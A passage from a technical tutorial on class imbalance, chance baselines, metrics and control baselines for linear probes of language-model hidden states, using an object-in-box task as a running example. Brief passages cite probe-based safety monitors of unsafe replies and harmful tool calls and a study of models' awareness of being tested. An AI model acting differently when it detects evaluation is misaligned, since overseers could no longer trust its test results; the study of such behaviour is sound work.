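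A third option is to train with the plain loss and move the threshold for a "yes" afterwards, from 50% to 1.1% or any other value that works well on development data. One trained probe then gives every available trade-off between recall and precision, and its outputs remain estimates of the true probabilities. If these estimates are accurate and a missed object is r times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/(1 + r).

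In theory, weighting and moving the threshold can be equivalent. In terms of log-odds, the ideal weighted output of a binary probe is

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + log(w_yes/w_no).

For the watch, the last term is log 86.5, or 4.46. If the true log-odds are a linear function of the hidden state, the class weights change the probe's constant but not its direction.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect this. It proves that under certain conditions, training on next-word prediction leads to hidden states that are approximately linear in the log-probabilities of the concepts behind a text. The theorem doesn't cover weighting, and an object's location may not meet its conditions. Where the log-odds are not linear in the hidden state, a linear probe can't fit every case exactly, and the weights influence which cases it fits best. The weights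 may then also change the probe's direction, which matters to anyone who wants to erase that direction from the model.

Logit adjustment extends the threshold method to several classes. After plain training, we subtract the logarithm of each class's prevalence from its score. In the global probe, "none" gains 0.08 and each box gains 4.47, so each box gains 4.39 relative to "none", which is the logarithm of 80, the ratio of the two weights. We can also build the correction into the loss by adding the logarithms to the scores during training and leaving them out at test time. Like the weights, a fixed shift of 4.39 has little effect once the scores have become very large, whereas a threshold chosen on development data can move as far as necessary.

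All these methods also allow intermediate strengths. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether a model's intermediate answers to mathematical and logical problems were correct. They multiplied the inverse-frequency weight by a factor α and tuned it together with settings such as the learning rate. For the watch's local probe, α would change the ideal threshold as follows:

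| α | Weight of "yes" relative to "no" | Probability above which the probe answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 8.65 | 10.4% |
| 0.0116 | 1 | 50% |

On data like their training data, the probes' predicted probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 1 to 14 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues did not report how much of this difference was due to the choice of α.

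### Evidence that weighting can help or harm

The most systematic comparison of losses comes from cell biology. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Dong and Zhong, 2026) tests six losses in 162 runs, training three models to recognise cell types in three data sets. Its main score is macro F1, the average over all classes of F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

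| Data set | Plain cross-entropy | Inverse-frequency weights | Logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiple sclerosis | 0.656 | 0.721 | 0.650 |
| blood cells (Zheng68K) | 0.711 | 0.704 | 0.704 |
| pancreas | 0.794 | 0.816 | 0.761 |

Logit adjustment raised recall on rare cell types but had the lowest precision on them of all six losses, as we would expect from a lower threshold. The class-balanced loss, a gentler form of weighting, improved both precision and recall on average. It assumes that each additional example of a class adds less new information, so it gives common classes a little more weight than inverse frequency does. With Dong and Zhong's setting, the weight ratio in the global probe would fall from 80 to 1 to about 65 to 1.

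They also found that changing the loss helped most for classes with the fewest training examples. The correlation between the gain and the logarithm of class size was −0.77 across 19 rare classes. Two things weaken this as evidence that changing the loss would help for boxes with eight worlds each. They measured each class's gain using whichever of the six losses scored best on it, which inflates the gain most in the smallest classes, where scores are noisiest. They also retrained all or part of the underlying models instead of keeping them frozen.

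With a frozen model, the results are less favourable. *Per-Aetiology Contrastive Severity Embeddings with Phonological Pseudo-Labelling for Multilingual Dysarthric Speech* (Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts, 2026) used linear probes to grade how severely a disease had affected people's speech. For amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the training data contained 1,501 mild, 207 moderate, 231 severe and 151 healthy samples.

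| Training | F1 for moderate cases | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| inverse-frequency weights | 0.038 | 0.586 |
| no weights | 0.589 | 0.788 |

The weighted probe labelled most moderate cases as severe. It found all the severe cases, but only 32% of its "severe" predictions were right. A method that labels each sample by its 15 nearest neighbours did about as well as the unweighted probe, so the moderate cases were distinguishable.

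Muller and colleagues attribute the collapse to the weights combined with the similarity between moderate and severe speech. The threshold effect alone can't explain it, because the usual formula gives moderate samples a weight of 2.52 and severe ones 2.26, which should shift borderline predictions between the two slightly towards "moderate". The weights may instead have changed the probe's directions, but nobody has tested this.

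*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) offers clearer evidence of such a change. Its probes predicted whether a safety classifier would label a language model's reply as unsafe, as it did for about 2% to 12% of replies. The probes took as input the distances between a reply's hidden states and those of 600 reference examples, so that a probe trained on one model could also work on another.

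They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe reply receives a higher score than a random safe one. Balancing the classes in training changed this score by the following number of percentage points:

| Data set | Same model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| Toxic-chat | −0.2 | −0.9 |

Moving the threshold cannot change AUROC, because it doesn't change the order of the replies. The weights must therefore have changed how the probe ranks the replies, mostly for the worse. But balancing helped substantially when Bakker and Louizos used a probe that also had to learn which tokens to focus on. They suggest that without balancing, rare unsafe replies have too little influence on which tokens the probe learns to focus on.

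Weighting also complicates comparisons with accuracy baselines. Bei and colleagues trained a probe to sort words from *Pride and Prejudice* into time, space, causality, character and "others". It was right 94% of the time, compared with 47% for the same probe on random vectors. But 70% of the words belonged to "others", so the probe beat a rule that always answers "others" by only 24 points. The random-vector probe did worse than this rule partly because its class weights discouraged the most common answer.

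Weighting had limited success on causality, the rarest class in that study. Its 17 training examples each had a weight of 41.89, compared with 0.28 for examples of "others". The probe found six of the eight test cases, with a precision of 50%. Eight cases are too few to say how well it would do on a larger sample.

### Choosing a method for the purpose

A test of whether a hidden state contains any information about an object's location should not depend on the choice of threshold. A good starting point is to train a probe with plain cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights, then score it by AUROC or by precision over the whole range of recall. An experimenter can then train a second probe with weighted cross-entropy as a check. If the second probe ranks the cases better, the first missed some of that information.

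For a list of a box's contents, false alarms matter as much as omissions, so an unweighted probe with a threshold chosen on development data works better than one trained with full inverse-frequency weights. An unweighted probe is also better when someone needs the probabilities themselves, for example to measure how uncertain a reconstructed map is. If only a weighted binary probe is available, dividing its odds by the ratio of the positive to the negative class weight approximately corrects them, provided the weights' effect has not faded during training.

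Inverse-frequency weights make sense when every class should count equally, as in an 8-way comparison of "none" with the seven boxes. They can also help when training is short or when the probe has to learn which tokens to read. Logit adjustment has the same goal and needs no second round of training. For the global probe in the box task, it would be worth reporting both versions and how many times each predicts "none".

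## What chance accuracy means for 8-way and binary probes

Tang and colleagues quote a chance level of about 0.12 for their global probes and about 0.5 for their local ones. In the worked example, however, always answering "none" is right for 92 of the 100 objects. Chance accuracy depends on the method of guessing, so a probe can score far above one chance level and still be below another.

### Three ways to guess

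Suppose a predictor ignores the hidden state and gives answer c with a fixed probability q_c. If class c has a prevalence of π_c, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = Σ q_c π_c.

Uniform guessing sets every q_c to 1/K, so its accuracy is always 1/K because the prevalences add up to 1. Proportional guessing gives each answer at a rate equal to its prevalence (q_c = π_c), so its accuracy is the sum of the squared prevalences. The majority baseline always gives the most common answer, so its accuracy is the largest prevalence. No choice of q_c can do better, because Σ q_c π_c is a weighted average of the prevalences.

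In the worked example, the global labels are 92% "none", 3% "Box 1" and 1% for each of Boxes 2 to 6. Proportional guessing is therefore right with probability 0.92² + 0.03² + 5 × 0.01² = 0.848. The other values follow in the same way:

| Way of guessing | Global | Local, Box 1 queried | Mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| proportional | 84.8% | 94.2% | 83.6% |
| best constant | 92% | 97% | 91% |

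scikit-learn's *DummyClassifier* offers all three under the names "uniform", "stratified" and "most_frequent". It takes the prevalences from the training labels, so its constant answer may not be the most common one in the test set.

A global probe with 90% accuracy would be seven times as accurate as uniform guessing but still less accurate than the majority baseline. Plain accuracy counts as evidence only if it exceeds the majority baseline, because a probe can reach that baseline using only its bias terms, with all its weights at zero.

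### Counting only the mentioned objects

Because the labels are so skewed, Tang and colleagues also report non-trivial accuracy, which counts only the objects the text mentions (nine in the worked example).

For the global probe, the filter removes most of the advantage of a constant answer. Only the jar is in no box, so "none" is right for one object in nine. The best constant answer is now "Box 1", which is right for three of the nine, but this advantage is specific to the example, since another world may have most of its objects in Box 4.

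Over many worlds, "none" keeps a small advantage because removed objects accumulate. The text generator's settings imply about 9.4 objects at the start. If each operation handles a single object, one operation in three adds an object and one in three removes one. Averaged over texts with one to twelve operations, about 2.2 of 11.6 mentioned objects are in no box, so always answering "none" would have a non-trivial accuracy of about 19%. This is higher than the quoted 0.12 but far below 92%.

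Tang and colleagues leave out queries about empty boxes in most of their experiments, because no object could correctly complete them. This filter has much less effect on the baseline for the local probe. "No" is right for all nine objects if the query names Box 0, which is empty, for six if it names Box 1, and for eight if it names any of the other five boxes. Over all seven queries, "no" is right in 9 + 6 + 5 × 8 = 55 of 63 cases, or 87%. Without Box 0, it is right in 46 of 54, or 85%.

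| Probe | Uniform chance | Constant answer, all 100 objects | Constant answer, mentioned objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| global | 12.5% | 92% ("none") | 11% ("none"), 33% ("Box 1") |
| local, average of seven queries | 50% | 98.9% ("no") | 87.3% ("no") |
| mention | 50% | 91% ("no") | 100% ("yes") |

The global labels are unbalanced mainly because the text never mentions most of the 100 objects, and the filter removes exactly those. The local labels are also unbalanced because a mentioned object is in at most one of the seven boxes. If we ask about every box, always answering "no" is right at least six times out of seven in any world. For the mention probe, the filter makes the score meaningless, because every remaining label is "yes".

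*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar filter for chess, leaving empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares out of the board scores. Early in a game, most of the board can be predicted from the number of moves played. The filter lowered a linear probe's F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98.

The filter had a much larger effect on a weak readout. Karvonen and colleagues also reconstructed the board with a sparse autoencoder on the model's first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board. This readout had an F1 of 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they didn't. Nearly all of the 0.52 came from a token's position in the list of moves, though without the filter it might have looked like partial knowledge of the board.

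### Where 1/8 and 1/2 are exact

A predictor that ignores the hidden state and gives answer c with probability q_c finds a share q_c of the true cases of class c. Balanced accuracy, as in scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score*, averages these recalls, so its value is

(q₁ + q₂ + … + q_K)/K = 1/K,

whatever the prevalences. Always answering "none" has a recall of 100% for "none" and 0% for each of the seven boxes, for an average of exactly 1/8. Always answering "no" to the local question scores exactly 1/2. Under this metric, the three ways of guessing are equally good.

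K has to be the number of classes that occur in the test data. In the worked example alone, no object has the label "Box 0", so recall for this class is undefined. The average then covers seven classes, and always answering "none" scores 1/7, or 14.3%.

The values 1/8 and 1/2 also arise when probes are trained with inverse-frequency weights. An ideal probe trained this way outputs the probabilities that would hold if all classes were equally common. If the hidden state contains no relevant information, each of these probabilities is 1/K for K classes.

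In practice, chance patterns in the training data break the tie. If they favour "none" for every text, the probe's plain accuracy in the worked example is 92%, and if they favour "Box 4", it is 1%. Its balanced accuracy is about 1/8 in both cases. Tang and colleagues' chance levels are thus reasonable guesses for the average score of many uninformed probes trained as theirs were, but a single uninformed probe can score higher in plain or non-trivial accuracy.

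### Which metric answers which question

Balanced accuracy has its own weakness in the box task. We can compare three sets of answers to the local question for all 100 objects and all seven queries. Of these 700 cases, eight have the correct label "yes". The first set is always "no". The second is "yes" for every mentioned object, whichever box the query names. The third is correct except that it swaps the book and the pin, placing the book in Box 6 and the pin in Box 5, so it has two omissions and two false alarms.

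| Metric | Question it answers | Always "no" | "Yes" if mentioned | Book and pin swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | How many answers are right? | 98.9% | 92.1% | 99.4% |
| balanced accuracy | How many are right if both classes count equally? | 50% | 96.0% | 87.4% |
| balanced accuracy, mentioned objects only | The same, without the easiest cases? | 50% | 50% | 85.7% |
| recall | How many of the objects in the box does the probe find? | 0% | 100% | 75% |
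| precision | How many "yes" answers are right? | undefined | 12.7% | 75% |
| F1 | Are recall and precision both high? | 0% | 22.5% | 75% |
| macro-F1 | Is F1 high for both "yes" and "no"? | 49.7% | 59.2% | 87.4% |
| area under the ROC curve (AUROC) | Does a random "yes" case score above a random "no" case? | 50% | 96.0% | 87.4% |
| area under the precision-recall curve | How high is precision as the probe finds more objects? | 1.1% | 12.7% | 56.5% |
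| exact-state accuracy | How often is the whole list for a box right? | 14% | 0% | 71% |

The second set of answers contains no information about which box holds which object, yet it has a higher balanced accuracy than the third, because 637 of the 692 "no" cases concern objects that the text never mentions. Its balanced accuracy falls to 50% when only mentioned objects are counted. Non-trivial accuracy alone is also misleading, since always answering "no" scores 87%. Local probes are best scored by balanced accuracy over the mentioned objects, which combines the two corrections.

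### F1 and its changing baseline

For F1, which combines precision and recall, the score of an uninformed probe depends on the prevalence. Always answering "no" gets 0, but always answering "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so that

F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

This is 18% when a tenth of the labels are "yes" and 67% when half of them are.

The difference matters in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), where Emami, Qiang and Graf probe for an object's location among other facts. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to write plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages, then trained a linear probe for each fact about the current state. They chose F1 as the metric because always answering "no" would score 0, and because the labels in their related test of whether an action is allowed were often over 90% negative.

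In the stacking task, the probe for whether the robot's arm is empty had by far the highest F1. In the delivery task, the facts about which place a package is at had the lowest. Emami and colleagues note that the labels for the empty arm are about evenly split, and that differences in label balance may explain the trend. The formula supports this caution, since an uninformed probe for the arm could reach an F1 of 67%. Comparing the arm probe's score directly with that of a rarer fact therefore exaggerates the difference in what the hidden states contain.

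Mendi and Bent evaluate a model that decides when to speak up. Their main metric is macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight, and they also report the rates of unnecessary and missed interventions. Micro-F1 instead pools the counts of all classes before computing the score. *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026) reports both scores for probes trained to identify the sources relevant to a question, a task in which a few sources account for most of the labels.

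For a probe that gives one answer per object, micro-F1 over all classes equals accuracy, according to the scikit-learn guide. Leaving "none" out of the average makes micro-F1 more useful for the global probe, because the score then counts only placements in boxes, and a probe that always answers "none" gets 0.

### Areas under curves

Like AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve depends only on how a probe ranks the cases. As the threshold falls, the probe answers "yes" more often and its recall rises. A common version of this area is average precision,

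AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ,

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the nth threshold. Random scores have an AP equal to the prevalence, so the reference value changes with the data set, while AUROC always has a reference value of 50%.

*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, warns that AUROC can obscure low precision when one class is rare. AP reflects the low precision, provided the data set has realistic prevalences. But the prevalences in the box task depend on an arbitrary stock of 100 nouns. If the stock had 1,000 nouns, answering "yes" for every mentioned object would have an AUROC of 99.6% instead of 96.0%, because nearly all the additional cases would be easy. Its AP would stay at 12.7%, because cases ranked below every true case don't affect precision.

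This supports using AP in the box task, but not in general. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) refutes the common belief that the precision-recall area is generally better for rare classes, and shows that it can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive labels are more frequent. In the box task, such a group could be the queries about boxes that hold three objects.

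Neither area can reveal a badly placed threshold. *Restoring balance* (2024) points out that both are independent of a classifier's constant term, the part that class imbalance affects most, so it mostly uses balanced accuracy to compare ways of rebalancing the training data. A location probe could rank the objects perfectly and still list the wrong contents for every box, so checking those lists also requires precision and recall at the threshold in use.

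### Whole maps instead of single cells

Exact-state accuracy counts a world as correct only if every label in it is right. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside per-cell accuracy. In this study, a language model steers an agent through a 5 by 5 grid. At each step it receives an observation of only the four neighbouring cells, but earlier observations remain available. Linear probes use the hidden state of the last prompt token to predict whether each of the 25 cells is free, an obstacle or still unseen.

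For each cell, their baseline always predicts that cell's most common training label. The last column of the table shows how many whole maps would be right, calculated as if errors in different cells were independent.

| Predictor | Cells right | Whole maps right | Whole maps expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| most common label at each position | about 61% | 0% | less than 0.001% |
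| probe on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 97.9% | 79.0% | 59% |
| probe on GPT-OSS-20B | 96.3% | 72.2% | 39% |

The baseline's per-cell accuracy looks respectable, but the baseline never gets a whole map right. The probes recover more whole maps than they would if their errors were independent, so their mistakes are concentrated in a minority of maps. Maps with errors have an average of about 2.5 wrong cells for the Qwen probe and 3.3 for the GPT-OSS-20B probe.

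These probes have a separate linear output for every cell, which the earlier grid study of GPT-OSS-20B did not include. Luo and colleagues show that a linear probe of this form can read a map from the model's hidden states. Their result doesn't settle whether one would work in the earlier study, because they used much smaller grids and a different task.

Exact-state accuracy is a strict metric when there are many labels. If each of 100 global probes were right 99% of the time and their errors were independent, all 100 would be right for only 37% of worlds. The exact-state score can therefore be low even when the probes recover a lot of information about individual objects.

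### A balanced accuracy that rests on two cases

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used linear probes to predict whether a model would propose a harmful tool call, such as running a program to filter out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. For each model, they chose the layer with the highest balanced accuracy on about 2,560 responses.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Probe balanced accuracy |
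|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 99.92% | 93.83% | 96.91% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 318 | 87.57% | 83.21% | 85.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,715 | 67.49% | 73.39% | 73.66% |

For the first two models, the probe is less accurate than a constant answer, but its balanced accuracy is far above 50%. For Ministral-3-8B, with 318 unsafe responses, this combination is reasonable evidence that the hidden states contain information about the upcoming action.

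For Qwen3.5-9B, the 96.91% figure depends on two responses from the same family of scenarios. The 2,560 responses came from 16 scenarios in five languages, with 32 samples for each of the 80 inputs. The probe reads the hidden state just before the response begins, so all 32 samples of an input share one hidden state and get the same prediction.

The reported figures exactly fit a probe that flags five of these 80 inputs, or 160 responses, including the two unsafe ones:

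accuracy = (2 + 2,400)/2,560 = 93.83%,

balanced accuracy = ½ (2/2 + 2,400/2,558) = 96.91%.

The precision is then 2/160, or 1.3%. If the probe had missed one of the two unsafe responses, its balanced accuracy would have been about 72%. If both responses came from the same input, a probe that flagged five inputs at random would have flagged that input one time in 16, and there were 32 layers to choose from.

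Balanced accuracy gives a rare class the same weight as a common one, however few examples it has, so it should always be reported with the number of cases in each class. Bonás and colleagues warn about this problem. When they resampled the 11 scenario families to estimate uncertainty, 35% of the draws contained no unsafe response, which left balanced accuracy undefined. Case counts matter for the global probes too, because a test set might contain only a handful of worlds for a given object and box.

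### Rescaling a score, and what this cannot correct

One way to compare scores with different baselines is to measure how much of the possible improvement the probe achieves:

rescaled score = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

The rescaled score is 0 at the baseline and 1 for perfect answers. Scikit-learn's "adjusted" option computes this score for balanced accuracy, using a baseline of 1/K. For Luo and colleagues' map probes, where the baseline is 61% of cells correct, the score is about 0.9 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.95 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

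The rescaled score depends heavily on the baseline. The local answers with the book and pin swapped have a non-trivial accuracy of 59/63, or 93.7%. Their rescaled score is 0.87 with uniform chance as the baseline, but (59 − 55)/(63 − 55) = 0.50 with the constant answer "no".

A baseline close to 1 also magnifies small differences. For the local probe, dividing by 1 − 0.873 makes random errors in the score almost eight times as large. For Qwen3.5-9B in the tool-calling study, the rescaled accuracy is (2,402 − 2,558)/(2,560 − 2,558) = −78, while the same probe's rescaled balanced accuracy is 0.94. Rescaled values of different metrics are therefore not comparable.

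The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. Tang and colleagues' ternary probes at the object token have a ceiling of about 83%, because the box's name comes later in the text. In such cases, the ceiling should replace the 1 in the denominator.

Finally, rescaling corrects only for the score a predictor could get without any input. A predictor that answers "yes" for every mentioned object has a balanced accuracy of 96.0% over all 100 objects, or 0.92 after rescaling, even though its answers contain no information about which box an object is in.

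## Baselines that must be measured: shuffled labels, untrained networks and the text alone

Chance levels such as 1/8 apply to a predictor that receives no input. A probe receives thousands of numbers per example and can beat chance without using anything the model learned in training. It may fit random patterns in a small data set, use information that even an untrained network passes on, or rely on words in the text that tend to occur with the label.

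A probe on an untrained network can score well above guessing. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to classify time series that language models had received as digits and plots. Guessing gave an average F1 below 0.30, while probes on three trained models reached 0.61 to 0.67. But a probe on a model with random weights reached 0.58, so the trained models' advantage over it was only 0.03 to 0.09. No formula for chance would have predicted the 0.58, so it had to be measured by training a probe.

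### Shuffled labels

The simplest baseline to measure is the score of a probe trained on shuffled labels. We keep the hidden states the same, shuffle the labels among the examples, retrain the probe with the same settings and score it again. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, repeats this ten times and averages the scores.

The shuffles can also serve as a significance test:

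p = (1 + number of shuffled probes that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

Ten label shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 9%, while 99 shuffles can reach 1%. Every shuffle has to repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer, so that choosing the best layer inflates the shuffled probes' scores as well as the real probe's.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) simulated a test for whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions in training, with no real effect present. A permutation test that refitted the probe gave a false alarm 2% of the time, while a bootstrap that kept the probe fixed did so up to 9% of the time.

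In the box task, all seven queries about a world have the same global label for the watch, so these labels should be shuffled together. We can give each world the watch's location from another world and derive the seven local labels from it. Shuffling the 4,900 sentences one by one would give near-copies of the same world different global labels, which never happens in the real data. The shuffled scores would then vary too little, and a global probe that scored well by chance could look significant. Shuffling by world also reveals when a split puts the same world in both the training and test data, because the probe scores above chance on false labels.

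Shuffling the labels breaks every link between them and the hidden states, including uninteresting ones. A probe that detects only whether the text mentions the watch would therefore beat the shuffled-label baseline.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

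For the box task, we could shuffle the watch's location only among worlds whose text mentions the watch. The shuffled probe could still learn that unmentioned objects are in no box. Any advantage of the real probe would have to come from information about what happened to the watch.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffled labels follow no rule, so even a very flexible probe scores near chance on new examples. This baseline therefore doesn't measure how much of a task a probe could learn by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a different kind of random label to measure this.

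They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for every word in the vocabulary and kept it for all occurrences, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising words and memorising what goes with them, but it can then apply them to new sentences. They define

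selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The control accuracies for the untrained network and for layer 2 follow from the other two columns:

| Hidden states | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
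| untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one also learned most of the random labels. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Control tasks can also help in choosing a probe. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe to 10 dimensions, its control accuracy fell to 64.0%, while its accuracy on the real task fell by only 0.2 points.

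Selectivity rests on the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.5% on a control task and 94.3% on the real one. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Hewitt and Liang's own results support the objection. The same linear probe had control accuracies from 65% to 76%, depending on which hidden states it was given. They attribute this variation to how easily the probe can identify the word from each set of hidden states. Control accuracy therefore reflects the hidden states as well as the probe.

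The problem is worse in the box task. The final "the" is the same word in every example, so a random label per word would be constant. We could instead assign random labels to the seven possible queries, for example "yes" whenever the query names Box 4. A linear probe would probably get close to 100%, because the final hidden state has to carry the number of the queried box. Even a useful local probe would then have low or negative selectivity. Barez and colleagues write in their survey that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether a probe relied on spurious features. The information may still be present.

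### Random directions

A binary linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, which we can compare with random directions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) took a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary conversations and checked whether a prompt's score along it predicts how much awareness of being tested the model's reply shows. The correlation was below 0.19 at the best layer of each of six models, and random directions reached a higher peak correlation in four of them.

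Random directions are a weak baseline for a probe's accuracy because they aren't fitted to the labels. They are more useful for interventions, where they show how much any disturbance of the same size would change the output. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) shifted hidden states along directions for concepts such as intention and obligation. They repeated each shift at the same strength along a random direction and along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

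A fair control for erasing the "removed" signal would also match the erasure's strength, by subtracting a random vector as long as the one the real erasure subtracts. Erasing just the component along a random direction will rarely change an answer, because in a hidden state with 5,120 entries that component typically has only 1/√5,120, or 1.4%, of the vector's length. The component along a probe's direction may be much larger.

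### The same network with untrained weights

None of these baselines shows whether the model's training contributed anything. To test that, we can give all weights random values, run the same texts through the network and train the same probe on the resulting hidden states. Even random attention mixes vectors from earlier tokens into later ones, so the final hidden state contains information about the words in the text, in scrambled form.

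Li and colleagues used this baseline for Othello. The table shows the lowest error at any layer, with squares labelled black, white or empty.

| Predictor | Squares wrong |
|---|---|
| always "empty" | 47% |
| linear probe, untrained network | 26.7% |
| linear probe, trained network | 20.4% |
| two-layer probe, untrained network | 25.4% |
| two-layer probe, trained network | 1.7% |

The linear probe on the trained network has a lower error than always answering "empty", but about three quarters of that improvement also appears when the network has random weights. For the two-layer probe, training the network lowers the error by almost 24 points.

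If the probe on an untrained network is badly trained, the baseline is too low and the trained model looks better than it is. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of only 34% to 37% for a linear probe on a randomly initialised Othello network, compared with 71% to 73% in the earlier study. Always answering "empty" would have beaten their probe, so the probe probably did not train properly. One possible cause is that an untrained network's hidden states can be much smaller than a trained network's, so the same learning rate is too low. Putting both sets of hidden states on the same scale and tuning each probe separately reduces this risk.

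The untrained-network baseline also depends on the form of the input. In the time-series study, a probe on the random-weight model averaged an F1 of 0.57 when the data were given as digits. When the data were given only as plots, it scored the same as majority guessing on all six data sets, while probes on the trained models averaged 0.60 to 0.68. The baseline also depends on how much of the network is random. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, which gives a stronger baseline than randomising the whole network.

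A probe may still do better on a trained network than on an untrained one only because the trained network better preserves information about the input words. In the box task, the hidden state at the final "the" could clearly represent which objects were named without encoding any of their locations.

### A classifier that sees only the text

To test for this, we can train a classifier on the text alone. Kazei compared each probe with the best of four such classifiers, which used word counts, features such as length, or added information about a question's topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best classifier by 7.4 percentage points at predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer. The margin was only 2.4 points for predicting whether an answer would be correct, which is within the variation between splits.

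A text baseline can also be a fixed rule. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), the study of coloured beakers that Kim and Schuster re-examined, includes a baseline that always predicts that nothing has changed since the start. In a text adventure game, this prediction is right for 74.1% of entities but only 9.7% of complete states, and for the beakers it is right for no complete states.

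When a baseline is estimated, the significance test must include the uncertainty in that estimate. Braun corrected each probe for how easily the two sets of questions could be distinguished by their text alone. Re-estimating this correction on different splits gave a standard deviation 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the permutation test. When Braun included this variation, the study's only significant result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745.

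The text determines every object's location, so a short program that reads the text could score 100%, and no probe could beat that. Comparing a probe with a text baseline is therefore informative only if the experimenter states what the baseline may use.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, makes this choice explicit. The floor is the best score achievable from a declared set of simple inputs, O. The ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input, I. For a target T that is a number, with scores measured as the share of variance explained, they are

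floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the target once O is known, and E takes the average over examples. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose the target has a variance of 10, which falls to 4 on average once we know O and to 2 once we know the full input. The floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8. A probe that scores 0.6 gives no evidence of anything beyond O, while one that scores 0.7 recovers half of the headroom between the floor and the ceiling. For categorical targets, Garg uses accuracy instead. The formula is then the rescaled score with a measured floor in place of chance and a ceiling that can be below 1.

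The ceiling matters when the data change, because a probe's score can fall when the data contain less information, even if the model's representation is no worse. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies and probed for the studies' total precision, which depends on how much their true effects differ. On data where this was harder to infer, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered a similar share of the headroom in both cases, 78% on the original data and 82% on the harder data.

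Garg also calculated floors for published probes. Earlier researchers had predicted the coordinates of places from the hidden states of two Llama-2 models. Garg's floor for these probes used only the letter sequences in each place's name.

| Places | Floor from spelling | Probe scores, smaller and larger model |
|---|---|---|
| world | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.91 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |

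For places around the world, the probes recover 70% and 77% of the headroom. Their scores for New York City are not evidence of a map, because many place names there contain a borough or a number that reveals the location.

Changing the test data can lower a text-only baseline. When the task was to predict whether a statement is true, a classifier given only the wording scored 97% to 99% on statements that compare two numbers. The same classifier scored 49% when the test data switched to Spanish–English translations, while probes tested with the same switch still scored 97%.

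### Othello measured against a floor

For Othello, Garg used three baselines, each adding information to the one before. None of them simulates the flipping of discs. The maximum accuracy is 100%, because the moves determine the board. The linear probe for black, white and empty was right on 74% of squares, and the one for "mine", "yours" and empty was right on 99%.

| What the floor knows | Floor, absolute colours | Headroom recovered | Floor, relative colours | Headroom recovered |
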